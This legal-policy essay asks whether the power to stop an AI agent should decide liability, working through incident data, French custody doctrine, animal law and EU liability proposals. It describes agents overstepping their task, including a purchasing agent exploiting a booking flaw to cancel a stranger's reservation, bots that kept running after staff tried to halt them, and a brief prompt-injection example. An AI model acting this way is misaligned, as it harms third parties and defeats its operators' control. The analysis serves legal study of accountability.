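# Should the power to interrupt an AI agent decide who is responsible for it?

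## What it means to interrupt an agent and to be responsible for it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as files, browsers, payment accounts or other software. For example, an agent can buy the items on a shopping list rather than only write the list, as a chatbot would. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a shift from models that produce content on request to systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Firms now leave such agents running for hours, and when one does damage, somebody has to bear the loss. One old idea is that the loss should fall on whoever could have stopped the agent.

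Suppose the owner of a six-person catering supply firm has an agent do the buying. It reads the stock sheet, compares wholesalers and orders on the company's card. Somebody has entered crates as single items on the sheet, so at 1:10 a.m. the agent starts to reorder everything that looks short. By five it has placed 140 orders, worth more than the firm earns in a year. When one wholesaler runs out of flour, a flaw in its booking system lets the agent cancel a bakery's reservation to free up more. The owner has a stop button on her phone, but she is asleep.

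The owner's firm is the *operator*, the party that runs the agent for its own purposes. (The European Union's AI Act calls this party the "deployer" and uses "operator" more broadly.) The company that developed and supplied the agent is the *provider*. The bakery is the injured third party, which did not choose the agent and could not interrupt it. Real cases also involve such third parties. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 reported failures of agents and chatbots. In one of them, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that people in the stranger's position are rarely told what happened or given a way to challenge it.

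### What "she could have stopped it" means

In its weakest sense, "the power to interrupt" means that a working button exists. Even this can fail, and Wang and colleagues count 81 incidents in which people could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system. In one, a smart speaker in an empty German flat began playing music at full volume at two in the morning. Its owner could not silence it from his phone, and the music stopped when the police went in and unplugged it.

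Other people may hold a button too. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that a model only emits requests, which ordinary software then executes, so that revoking a password or closing an account halts the agent whatever the model produces. In the catering firm's case the provider could suspend the service and the card issuer could refuse the payments. (All this is easier with an *interruptible agent*, one that neither resists a halt nor seeks it, which is an engineering problem in its own right.)

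The phrase can also mean that the person knew when to press. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders walked past him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it. He died ten days later. If people can fail to press a button when the danger is visible, they are even less likely to press one when it isn't. In 152 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. The owner could solve this problem by watching the agent all night, but she bought it so that she could sleep. Kolt likewise objects that too much human monitoring defeats the purpose of having agents.

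Finally, it can mean that pressing the button would have prevented the harm. This depends on the *time to intervene*, the interval between the first sign of a harmful action and the moment it becomes irreversible. If the wholesalers accept cancellations for an hour, an alarm at twenty past one would have saved nearly everything, while at half past six the button would still work but save nothing. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. In 54 of those, the agent was running with high autonomy, though such agents make up only about a third of the collection. In 42 incidents, somebody tried to stop the system or take over from it and failed. For example, staff at an Australian telecommunications firm tried to halt a bot that was sending out repair technicians by mistake, but it kept sending them. These counts overlap, and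 they cover incidents that reached the press and the incident databases, so they don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

Perez had two language models code a larger set of AI incidents and found that no stop occurred in about 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of informational and economic harm, and mostly the technical means in cases involving agents or machines that cause physical harm.

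### Ways of being liable

Suppose the bakery sues. Under *fault liability* it must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Sleeping is not careless. Leaving an agent overnight with an unlimited card and no alarm may well be, so a court would look at the stop button as one precaution among several, next to a spending cap and an alert loud enough to wake the owner. (English and American courts are slow to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss like the bakery's. The example sets that obstacle aside.)

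*Strict liability* means liability for harm without proof that the liable person did anything wrong. Since fault doesn't determine who is liable, the law needs another test, and control is a common one. French law, for instance, holds liable the person with custody of a thing, meaning the power to use, direct and control it. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that US courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

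A third route is liability for another's acts. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was careful. But an AI system has no legal personality, as the law firm Ashurst notes in its summary of the English position, so the purchasing agent cannot itself commit a legal wrong for which the firm would be liable. A court that wanted to hold the firm liable on this basis would have to reason by analogy. The analogy is attractive because American law defines an agent as someone who acts on another's behalf and "subject to the principal's control", in the words of the legal restatement that Kolt uses.

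Existing law still applies to the bakery. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing law can largely deal with AI harm without a special regime, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reported. Herbosch (2025) takes a similar view of American tort law in *Liability for AI Agents*, arguing that it needs refinement in places but no overhaul. However, the Taskforce's draft defined AI partly by the user's "limited ability" to control its output, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. If that definition is right, assigning liability by control is awkward because users tend to have little control.

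Rules of that sort come in two forms. A *capacity test* makes a person liable because she had the power to intervene, whether or not she used it. An *exercise test* makes her liable only if she actually used her power over the activity. The owner had a button but never pressed it that night, so if only that night counts, she is liable under the capacity test but not under the exercise test. But she had also chosen the wholesalers, connected the card and written the reordering rule, and a court that counted those acts as use of her power could hold her liable under either test. The result under the capacity test also depends on what the court means by "could have stopped it". She is liable if having the button is enough, but she may not be if the button must have been able to save the bakery's flour, because nothing woke her in time.

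Firms can also plan around both tests. An owner might prefer an agent with no interrupt button under a capacity test, but keep the button and never press it under an exercise test. Whether people respond this way is an empirical question that courts and legislatures have already tested, largely unintentionally, on banks and website owners.

### No blame without control

The capacity test draws on the moral intuition that people should not answer for what they could not control. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, give a version for blame: "People are blameworthy only for things within their control." This principle excuses people who lacked control, but it does not imply that everyone who had control is to blame.

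Andreas Matthias (2004) based the best-known argument about machines on this intuition in *The responsibility gap*. Ordinarily, he observes, the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns the house down in normal use, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. The manufacturer passes control to the operator by telling her in the manual what the machine will do.

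Machines that learn upset the arrangement. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. She loses it down a hole in a sandstorm, and nobody would hold her responsible. In a second case, the vehicle's software learns from the terrain it crosses, and the vehicle falls into a hole on its own. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on data the vehicle had gathered on Mars. Software agents weaken control further, because their makers can't see them act and may hear of a fault only much later. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. Society can either give up the machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

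*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to present-day agents, whose users, developers and deployers all lack "complete control" of what they do. But complete control is a demanding standard. No employer has it over an employee, yet the law makes employers pay for harm their employees cause. A related weakness of the 2004 argument is that Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although strict liability does not depend on blame. Even in morals, a person can be responsible for something without being to blame for it. Van de Poel and Sand describe someone who, during a seizure, slaps another person and hurts them badly. The slapper is not to blame, but once recovered seems to owe the victim some help, such as calling a doctor.

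The more direct reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to give up control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control during the seizure, but knew of the risk, could weigh it, and drove anyway, which is enough to make the driver responsible. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there is a responsibility gap. In their view, a harm may be blameless, and if it isn't, designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

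If we apply the reasoning from the epilepsy case to the catering firm, the moment that matters is the evening before, when the owner left the agent running, rather than the small hours. She knew, or should have known, that purchasing software can order the wrong things, so she is responsible for the ruinous orders. It is harder to say who is responsible for the bakery's flour. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could foresee the harm, and few people who sell catering supplies would expect a purchasing agent to find a flaw in someone else's booking system, though each published incident makes that ignorance a little harder to excuse.

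### Four readings of the question

Whether the power to interrupt should decide who is responsible can mean at least four things.

The power to interrupt might be *necessary* for responsibility, so that nobody is responsible for an agent she could not have stopped. This rule would write the responsibility gap into law. It protects an owner who never had a real chance to act, but it leaves the bakery with its loss. It also becomes worse for victims as agents get faster, because more people will be excused for having had too little time to intervene.

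Or the power might be *sufficient*, so that whoever could have stopped the agent must pay. Taken literally, this rule covers far too many people, including the card issuer. The riders in the station all passed within reach of the button, but American tort law generally puts no duty on strangers to rescue. A workable version has to require some other tie between the person and the agent, such as ownership or profit, and that tie may then be the main reason the person is responsible.

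On another reading, the power to interrupt is a *measure* of each party's share of responsibility. This suits AI agents because, as Axios notes, responsibility can be split among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user who gave it the task. But shares of control are hard to calculate. Suppose the firm could have been saved only if the owner had halted the agent and the card issuer had blocked the payments already in the queue. If neither acted, each can truthfully say that acting alone would not have saved the firm. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a similar puzzle, in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake that two doses are enough to poison. The lake would have been poisoned without any one of the doses, yet it seems wrong to hold none of the three responsible. A sensible measure would have to count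 what each party could have done together with the others.

On the last reading, the law should *require* the operator to have the power to interrupt. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue on moral grounds for a "duty of moral control", and think that the debate over responsibility gaps has distracted from "control gaps", the distance between the control somebody has and the control they ought to have. This reverses the order, since the operator's responsibility comes first and obliges her to have control. An owner who goes to bed with no spending cap and no alarm has therefore failed in her duty even if nothing goes wrong overnight, and removing the button to escape liability would itself be a breach. The duty still does not settle who pays when she has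 set the cap, tested the alarm and kept the button by her bed, and the bakery loses its flour anyway.

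## The stolen car and the escaped animal: custody in civil law

Under French law, whoever has *custody* (*garde*) of a thing must pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless. A case about a stolen car settled what custody means.

On the night of 24 December 1929, somebody stole a car from a street in Nancy. It belonged to a doctor named Franck, whose son had borrowed it and parked it there. The thief ran over and killed a postman named Connot. Nobody identified the thief, so Connot's family sued the doctor. In 1936 the civil chamber of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, sided with the family, reasoning that the theft had not ended the owner's legal power over his car. A court of appeal refused to follow that ruling, and on 2 December 1941 the combined chambers of the Cour de cassation agreed with the court of appeal. They held that Franck, "deprived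 of the use, direction and control of his car", had lost custody of it to the thief.

The Université d'Orléans' *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, a chapter of a law course, explains these terms using everyday tools. A person has *direction* of a thing if they decide what it is for, such as using a ladder to pick fruit. They have *control* if they give the instructions for handling it, such as how to work a chainsaw. *Use* means having the thing at one's service, and it carries little weight on its own. La Médiation de l'Assurance (2025), the French insurance ombudsman, wrote that just driving somebody else's car does not make the driver its custodian. Custody passes only if use, control and direction all pass to the driver. If software counts as a thing, the owner of the catering firm would have all three powers over her purchasing agent, because it bought stock for her business, she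 had given it that task, and she had written its reordering rule.

The rule that makes custodians liable is now article 1242 of the Civil Code (article 1384 until 2016). *Custodian's Liability* (Wagner, 2012) explains that the code's drafters meant the phrase about things in one's custody only to introduce the next two articles, on animals and ruined buildings. Judges turned it into a general rule, starting with an 1896 judgment about a towboat whose boiler had exploded and killed a man working on board. Nobody could show that his employer was at fault, so the Cour de cassation relied on the phrase to hold the employer liable. In 1930, in the *Jand'heur* case, which concerned a pedestrian hit by a truck, the court stopped accepting proof of due care as a defence. According to the French legal site mafr.fr, it did so because fault had become very hard to prove once machines caused so much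 of the damage.

A custodian can still escape liability by proving that an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside event caused the harm. The law presumes that the owner is the custodian unless the owner proves that custody passed to somebody else. Special statutes now govern most accidents involving things, including road accidents since 1985 and defective products since 1998, and article 1242 covers the rest.

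*Franck* was hard on the postman's family. The thief was liable because he had control of the car, but they could not find him, and they could not hold the owner liable once he had lost control of it. France later set up a guarantee fund for the victims of unidentified drivers, which is one way to compensate people when the person liable under a control test cannot be found.

### The unconscious driver, the small child and the employee

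Later decisions rule out the reading that *Franck* excused the doctor because he could not have stopped the car.

In 1964 the Cour de cassation held a driver named Trichard liable for injuring another man during an epileptic seizure at the wheel, though he was no more able to brake than Franck had been. The court reasoned that a temporary loss of one's faculties is not an event external to the custodian, whether or not criminal law would class it as insanity. This is stricter than the previous section's moral argument, in which the epileptic driver was to blame for setting out despite knowing the risk, because Trichard's liability did not depend on what he knew. French reformers later wanted to write this rule into the code, and Wagner describes a draft under which a custodian's physical handicap would be no defence.

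The Cour de cassation's *Gabillet v. Noye* (1984) went further. Eric Gabillet, aged three, was sitting on an improvised see-saw with a stick in his hand when the see-saw broke. He fell, and the stick put out his friend's eye. His parents argued that a child who lacked discernment could not be liable. The court replied that Eric had the use, direction and control of the stick, and that judges did not need to ask whether he had any judgement. According to mafr.fr's *Jurisprudence. Ass. Plén., 9 mai 1984*, French judges had until then treated small children as incapable of liability, since fault requires knowing right from wrong. This had hurt victims, because the parents were liable only if the child was. The court may therefore have been more concerned with making the parents liable than with what a three-year-old can control.

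Employees are the opposite case. The courts consistently treat the employer as custodian of the things that employees use in their work, even though a worker on a ladder is the person best placed to notice that it is slipping. The employer need not be present. A 1937 ruling concerned the related rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do. The lower court had found that a company's director could not give its driver instructions. The Cour de cassation (1937) answered that the director had ordered the trip, and that an employer does not lose the power of direction merely by not going on the trip.

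So being able to stop a thing is neither necessary nor sufficient for being its custodian. The Orléans course compares an employee who picks fruit from his employer's ladder with a neighbour who borrows a ladder to mend his own roof. Both have the same freedom in handling the ladder, but only the neighbour becomes its custodian, because he is working for himself. The course calls custody a functional notion, meaning that judges look for the person who profits from the activity and then describe that person as having direction and control. It admits that the custodian's power can look "virtual", and that it is sometimes hard to say what the custodian could have done to prevent the accident.

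That makes it hard to cite custody as proof that civil law assigns responsibility for harm to whoever could have interrupted it. Under these decisions, the catering firm's owner would be in Trichard's position while she slept, and she would be liable. If she had employed a night clerk to sit beside the stop button, the clerk would not be the custodian, even if he had watched the orders go out and done nothing, though he might separately be at fault. In the terms of the previous section, custody is a capacity test, but the capacity is the standing power to decide what the thing does and for whom. A working stop button may be evidence of that power, but it isn't the power itself.

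### Structure and behaviour

Custody is also hard to assign when the person holding a thing has no access to the part that fails. In the liquid oxygen case, a cylinder of compressed gas exploded while a carrier was delivering it. A court of appeal held that custody had passed to the carrier, who had physical charge of the cylinder. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 1956 because the lower court had not asked whether the carrier had any power over the inside of the cylinder. When the dispute came back in 1960, the Cour de cassation upheld the liability of the company that had supplied the gas.

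Lawyers describe the result as two kinds of custody. The maker keeps *custody of the structure*, meaning what the thing is and how it was built. Whoever is handling the thing has *custody of its behaviour*, meaning what they do with it. A gas bottle's maker pays if it blows up by itself, but anyone who throws it at another person pays for the injury. Berthold Goldman had worked on the question in his 1946 doctoral thesis, a decade before the first judgment.

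This division fits AI agents well. The provider, which trains the model, would have custody of the structure, and the operator, which sets the task and connects the accounts, would have custody of the behaviour. In the catering firm's case, the mistaken orders fall under behaviour because they came from the error in the firm's own stock sheet. The cancelled flour reservation looks more like a matter of structure, because the owner never asked for anything like that, and a tendency to exploit a flaw in somebody else's booking system probably came with the model.

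In *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, a master's thesis from the University of Liège, Meunier (2026) argues that this division breaks down for systems that learn. The provider chooses the architecture and the training data, the operator supplies its own data and may train the model further, and the user's requests shape each output, so each has only part of the control. Meunier argues that nobody can say in practice how much of a bad output came from the original model and how much from its use. He considers making the provider and operator joint custodians, each liable to the victim for the whole sum, as Belgian courts treat the co-owners of an apartment building for its shared parts. The victim would not have to identify the true custodian, but the provider and operator would be treated alike despite their very unequal powers.

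French courts used a presumption to solve the same problem of proof in cases about bottles. In the Cour de cassation's *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981), a bottle of cider exploded in a shop and injured an employee, who was the only witness. The court of appeal dismissed her claim because only her word showed that the bottle had exploded by itself. The Cour de cassation reversed this decision because a cider bottle has a dangerous tendency of its own, so she did not have to rule out an outside cause. According to a commentary published with the translated judgment, where nobody can establish the exact origin of the harm, the court assumes an inherent defect, and the custodian of the structure is liable unless they prove otherwise. Applied to agents, this rule would make the provider pay whenever the logs do not show what happened, which would also give the provider a reason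 to keep good logs. Meunier's objection shows that somebody has to bear the uncertainty, but not that it should be the victim.

The provider's case is also stronger than the gas company's in one respect. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can watch it, change it or switch it off at any time, whereas a gas company can do nothing more about a cylinder it has shipped.

But the division was always narrow, and little of it survives in France. It applied only to things with their own internal dynamism and an internal defect. According to the Orléans course, it ended in 2002, when the European Court of Justice ruled that victims of defective products could not rely on an older national rule of this kind instead of the European product liability regime. The idea that one thing can have two custodians at once, each answerable for a different kind of failure, is still useful.

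### Animals that get out

The French Civil Code is stricter about animals than about cars. Under article 1243, the owner of an animal, or the person using it, is liable for the damage it does, whether it was in their custody or had strayed or escaped. The Cour de cassation applied this rule in *Montagnier v. Leydon* (1885) and explained it as a presumption that the owner or user was at fault, which only pure accident or a fault by the victim could rebut.

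This contrasts with *Franck*, because the owner of an escaped bull has no more use, direction or control of it than the doctor had of his car. According to the Orléans course, French judges had to disregard the words about escape when they built their general theory of custody from the articles on animals and buildings.

English law makes the same choice more explicitly. Under the Animals Act 1971, an animal's keeper is the person who owns it or has it in their possession. A keeper who loses ownership or possession remains the keeper until somebody else becomes one, so a person who abandons a dog by the roadside is still its keeper until another person takes it in. Somebody who catches a loose animal to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not become its keeper just by doing so.

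*Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) shows how strict this liability can be. Something frightened three horses in a field in Devon, and they broke through the fence and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The House of Lords held the owners liable by three votes to two, even though they had fenced the field properly.

It makes sense to treat the horse and the car differently. A thief who drives off takes over the decisions about the car, so the law can hold the thief liable instead of the owner, but nobody takes over when a horse bolts. Keeping the horse's last keeper liable gives the victim someone to sue and prevents owners with poor fences from being better off in law than owners with good ones.

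### An agent outside its permitted environment

An agent that leaves the systems its operator allowed it to use is like a stolen car if another person has taken it over, and like an escaped animal if no one has. This distinction has mattered in practice since at least July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

If a criminal copies the catering firm's passwords and runs the purchasing agent for his own ends, the case is close to *Franck*. He has the use, direction and control of the agent, and the owner has none of them. Many hijackings are less complete. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page follows them. The attacker then has some direction over the agent, but it is still working on the owner's account, and she can still cut off its card. On the insurance ombudsman's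 view that all three powers must pass, she would remain the custodian.

An unlawful taking does not always transfer custody. In 2020 the Cour de cassation heard the case of an eleven-year-old boy who had injured himself with a gun he found in the basement of a neighbour's house. The owners argued that the boy had become the gun's custodian, but the court disagreed, citing his age and the way they had stored the gun, with ammunition apparently within reach. This is hard to reconcile with the case of three-year-old Eric and his stick, unless the court was looking in both cases for a way to compensate the injured child.

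Owners who make theft easy may also lose the protection of *Franck*. In the Cour suprême du Cameroun oriental's *Arrêt N° 119/P du 8 février 1972* (1972), a man had lent his car to a friend, and the friend's nephew stole it and caused an accident. Cameroon had inherited the same article of the French code, but the court held the owner liable because he had been grossly negligent. An operator who leaves an agent's passwords in a public file could expect to be held liable too.

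When the agent escapes without a criminal's involvement, *Franck* can be read in two ways. If losing use, direction and control is enough to end custody, the operator stops being liable as soon as the agent gets out, and nobody replaces her as custodian, because software cannot be one. If custody ends only when it passes to another person, the operator remains liable. The Orléans course supports the second reading, because it describes the owner's defence as proof of a transfer, and an escaped agent has not been transferred to anyone. On that reading, the general rule for things and the special rule for animals give the same result.

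The animal rule is the better reading for agents, because an operator should not be able to shed liability by losing control, least of all when losing it was the danger. But the rule has limits. For species that are not dangerous by nature, the Animals Act makes the keeper liable only if the damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe. The damage must also result from an unusual trait, or from one that appears only at particular times or in particular circumstances, and the keeper must have known about the trait. The horses in *Mirvahedy* met this test because horses bolt when they panic, as their owners knew. An agent's tendency to exploit any flaw that helps it finish the task would be a comparable trait. It is doubtful that the catering firm's owner knew of this tendency, but the provider tests its models and would find it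 harder to deny knowing.

Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard, uses the comparison with animals to classify AI agents. In *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, a 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, he sorts them by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, by which he means their tie to a responsible party, or how far anyone can control them.

| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
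|---|---|---|
| Domesticated | Pomeranian: an Air Canada chatbot that promised a discount the airline did not want to honour | Pit bull: AI systems in military use |
| Not domesticated | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

He adds a "stray dog", an agent still running long after somebody started it for a task. He suggests practical measures for the agents without masters, such as having banking sites refuse any agent that lacks the equivalent of a collar naming its owner.

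This scheme conflates having a responsible owner with being controllable by measuring both on one scale. The law of animals exists largely because an animal can be out of control and still have an owner, as a dog does when it slips its lead. Weinstock says that if a wolf bites you there is no one to sue. That is true of a wolf born in the forest, but if the wolf had escaped from a zoo, English law would hold the zoo strictly liable. Agents are more like the zoo's wolf, because somebody started each one, or started the agent that started it. Under the last-keeper rule, Weinstock's fox and stray dog would both have an owner in law, and so would most of his wolves.

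Weinstock replies that he expects thousands of layers of agents reporting to one another, so that nobody could trace an act back to a person. That may happen, but the obstacle to liability would then be missing evidence, which is not a reason to put the agent in a class of things that nobody owns. The remedy would be his collar, a record of who started what.

### Whether anyone can have custody of software

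All this assumes that an agent can be in somebody's custody. The wording of article 1242 is no obstacle in France, since it refers simply to "things", and Wagner reports that the courts apply it to things of any kind. The bakery would have more trouble proving causation. French courts presume that a moving thing caused the harm if it struck the victim. If there was no contact, the victim has to show that the thing was badly placed, defective or behaving abnormally. Since software never strikes anybody, the bakery would have to argue that cancelling a stranger's reservation is abnormal behaviour for a purchasing agent. That seems right, but a person hit by a runaway truck would not have to show that the truck behaved abnormally.

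Quebec's code looks better suited at first. Article 1465 makes the custodian of a thing liable for harm caused by its "autonomous act", unless the custodian proves they were not at fault. Vermeys (2018), in *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, points out that lawyers have always taken this to mean autonomous movement. On that reading, the article easily covers a driverless car that hits a pedestrian but might not cover a chatbot that defames somebody. He thinks it should cover the chatbot too, because the text does not mention movement, and a law can cover later inventions if its purpose justifies this and its wording is broad enough.

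Custody troubles him more. He quotes the French jurist Jean Carbonnier, who held that a custodian must be able to supervise and master every element of the thing, perhaps including its "internal secrets", and must also exercise that power. Users of an AI system cannot see its code, which is often a trade secret, and its programmers cannot predict what it will do after it has learned from new data. On Carbonnier's view, it is hard to call either the users or the programmers its custodians.

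Carbonnier's standard is much more demanding than the one French courts have applied. Eric Gabillet, whom they held to be a custodian, could not have met it, and people don't lose custody of a car because they don't understand its engine. Opacity is a better argument for dividing custody, as in the liquid oxygen cases, than for denying that anyone has it. In 1999 the Cour de cassation held that a supermarket customer had acquired full custody of his shopping trolley, partly because the store had lent him an inert thing with no dynamism of its own. An AI agent does have dynamism of its own, so a court could consistently hold that the operator takes over only part of the custody and that the provider keeps the rest. Vermeys's point about learning is also weaker for today's commercial agents than it was in 2018. They remain hard to predict, but their underlying models mostly change when the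 provider chooses to release a new version, not while the agent is working.

Quebec's rule is weak for a different reason. Even if the user of an agent is its custodian, Vermeys expects her to avoid liability quite easily, because nobody expects a reasonably careful person to master a neural network. The catering firm's owner could point to her spending cap and tested alarm to prove that she took care, and the bakery would still bear its loss. He therefore proposes applying the code's next article, on animals, with "algorithm" in place of "animal". The algorithm's owner would then be strictly liable even if it had strayed or escaped, and whoever was using it at the time would be liable too. Since a customer who buys an Amazon Echo speaker does not acquire Alexa, the algorithm inside it, Amazon would be liable for what Alexa does. In the catering case, the provider would be liable first, as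 the algorithm's owner, and the firm would be liable alongside it, as the user.

The proposal replaces the test of control with one of ownership, which is usually easier to establish. It fits less well where the provider publishes its model for anyone to download and run. Vermeys cites a suggestion that responsibility should then fall on whoever built the application that made the damage possible. That is sensible, but it brings back the question of who decided what the software would do.

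Belgium has recently adopted a narrower rule. Its Cour de cassation (2003) had already given its own definition of the custodian as the person who uses a thing for their own account, enjoys it or keeps it, with the power to supervise and direct it. Book 6 of the new Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2025, keeps liability without fault for custodians but limits it in article 6.16 to defects in *tangible* things. Meunier traces the word to an amendment that members of parliament introduced to clarify the rule. A victim can still sue the custodian of a self-driving car, a drone or a surgical robot. The rule does not cover software that runs only on a computer, so in Belgium the bakery could not use it against anyone.

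The same reform made the rule on animals stricter. *L'exonération du gardien de l'animal* (Joisten, 2025) examines the new article 6.17, which leaves keepers less room for excuses. Delforge gives the example of a child who throws a firecracker at a horse's feet. The horse bolts and injures a passer-by, and its keeper is liable despite being unable to foresee the firecracker or hold the horse. The new text no longer mentions animals that have strayed or escaped, because the keeper remains liable for them in principle. Belgian law thus holds keepers strictly liable for a frightened horse they cannot stop, but its rule for things does not cover an agent that places orders all night.

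France may eventually do the same. The justice ministry's reform draft of March 2017 would likewise have confined the general rule to tangible things, and would have defined the custodian as the person with use, control and direction at the moment of the harmful event. It did not become law. Knetsch (2022) observed that a 2021 reform of security rights seemed to have made tort reform a lower priority, although the government still intended to rewrite tort law by statute.

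There is a case for restricting custody to tangible things, as Belgium does, but access to money, passwords and other people's systems is a better guide to danger. Wagner expects custody to remain a French peculiarity, because German and English law, and the main drafts for a common European law, do not dispense with fault merely because somebody possesses a thing. They reserve strict liability mostly for special dangers. A rule that covered everything intangible would apply to a spreadsheet macro as well as to an agent with a company credit card. But a tangibility test would treat a purchasing agent differently depending on whether it ran on a server or inside a robot that carried the flour, although the bakery's loss would be the same.

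## The European Union's tests of control, from 2020 to the 2026 product liability rules

European Union lawmakers have twice tried to define what control over software means in deciding who pays for damage. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed making the operators of AI systems liable because they control the risk, but the proposal never became law. In 2024 the Union adopted a product liability law that treats software as under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. The law covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

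### Frontend and backend operators

Both rules go back to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent panel set up by the European Commission. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), considered whether strict liability for machines such as self-driving cars should fall on the owner or the producer. The producer is often better placed to prevent accidents, but the owner decides when and where to use the machine and benefits from it. The experts chose a new term, "operator", for the person who controls the risk and benefits from the technology. They conceded that control is a "variable concept", ranging from switching the machine on to determining what it does. They added that as systems become more autonomous, whoever keeps updating the algorithms may have more influence than whoever starts the system.

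The European Parliament turned this idea into a draft regulation in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Its members approved the text on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In the draft, a *frontend operator* exercises a degree of control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation. A *backend operator* continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, and therefore also has some control over the risk. The catering firm would be the frontend operator of its purchasing agent, and the provider would be a backend operator unless the product liability law of the time already covered it as a producer.

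Parliament defined control as any action by which an operator "influences the operation of an AI-system" and so affects the risk to third parties. The definition is broad, but it covers what people do, not what they could stop. The owner controls the agent because she wrote its reordering rule and connected the card, whether or not she has a stop button. The card issuer does not become an operator merely because it could have refused the payments. The draft therefore contains an exercise test, but it also ties the degree of control to the "level of influence" an operator has over the risk, and a court could take that to include influence the operator never used.

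### Strict liability, presumed fault and the duty to monitor

Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable. A system was high-risk if it operated autonomously and had a significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people can reasonably expect. An annex was to list all such systems. Operators could not have avoided liability by proving that they had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure, an overwhelming outside event, would have excused them. In exchange, Parliament would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that causes a verifiable economic loss. The caps would have applied to each operation of a system, so if one accident injured ten people and their losses totaled €5 million, each would have received 40 percent of their loss.

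For all other systems, probably including a purchasing agent, the operator would have been liable only if at fault, but the law would have presumed fault. To rebut that presumption, the catering firm's owner would have had to prove that she chose a suitable agent, set it up properly, monitored it and installed its updates. The power to interrupt matters here because monitoring an agent does little good if nobody can stop it. An owner who slept with no alarm would probably have failed to rebut the presumption. The draft leaves open whether an automatic alarm counts as monitoring.

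The experts also treated a failure to stop as a matter of fault. In one example, a retailer keeps its delivery drones flying in a foreseeable storm, and one falls on a passer-by. The retailer may be strictly liable for operating drones at all, and it is also at fault for not interrupting the flights.

Parliament's draft would also have avoided the result in *Franck*, the French stolen-car case. If an intruder tampered with an ordinary AI system, its operator would still have had to pay whenever the intruder was untraceable or had no money.

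### Dividing the bill by degrees of control

Where a system had two operators, the experts proposed putting strict liability on the one with more control. Parliament preferred joint liability, which would let the victim claim the whole sum from any of them. An operator who paid in full could then recover part of the money from the others, in proportion to their control over the risk.

Suppose the missing flour costs the bakery €20,000. The draft probably didn't cover such a loss, because a cancelled reservation is neither an injury nor damage to property, but assume that it did. Three operators are liable, and a court puts their shares of control at 30 percent for the catering firm, 50 percent for the provider, and 20 percent for a software company that built the purchasing tool on the provider's model and keeps it running. The bakery claims the full €20,000 from the firm, which recovers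 €10,000 from the provider and €4,000 from the software company, and so bears €6,000 itself. If the software company is bankrupt, the other two must cover its €4,000. The draft doesn't specify how, but if they divide it in proportion to their own shares, the firm bears €7,500 in total and the provider €12,500.

The percentages are hard to determine. A court could ask how much each party could have reduced the risk. Leaving the software company aside, the firm might have been able to cut the chance of the cancellation by 80 percent by letting the agent only place orders, and the provider by 90 percent with better training. These figures add up to more than 100 because the two precautions overlap. If they work independently, together they remove 98 percent of the risk.

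If the court counts the firm's precaution first, the firm accounts for 80 of those 98 points, or 82 percent of the control. If it counts the provider's precaution first, the firm adds only 8 points, or 8 percent. Averaging the two gives 45 percent, which seems fair, but the draft contains no reason to choose that method over any other. The experts' rule would have the same problem, since the order of counting also determines which operator had more control.

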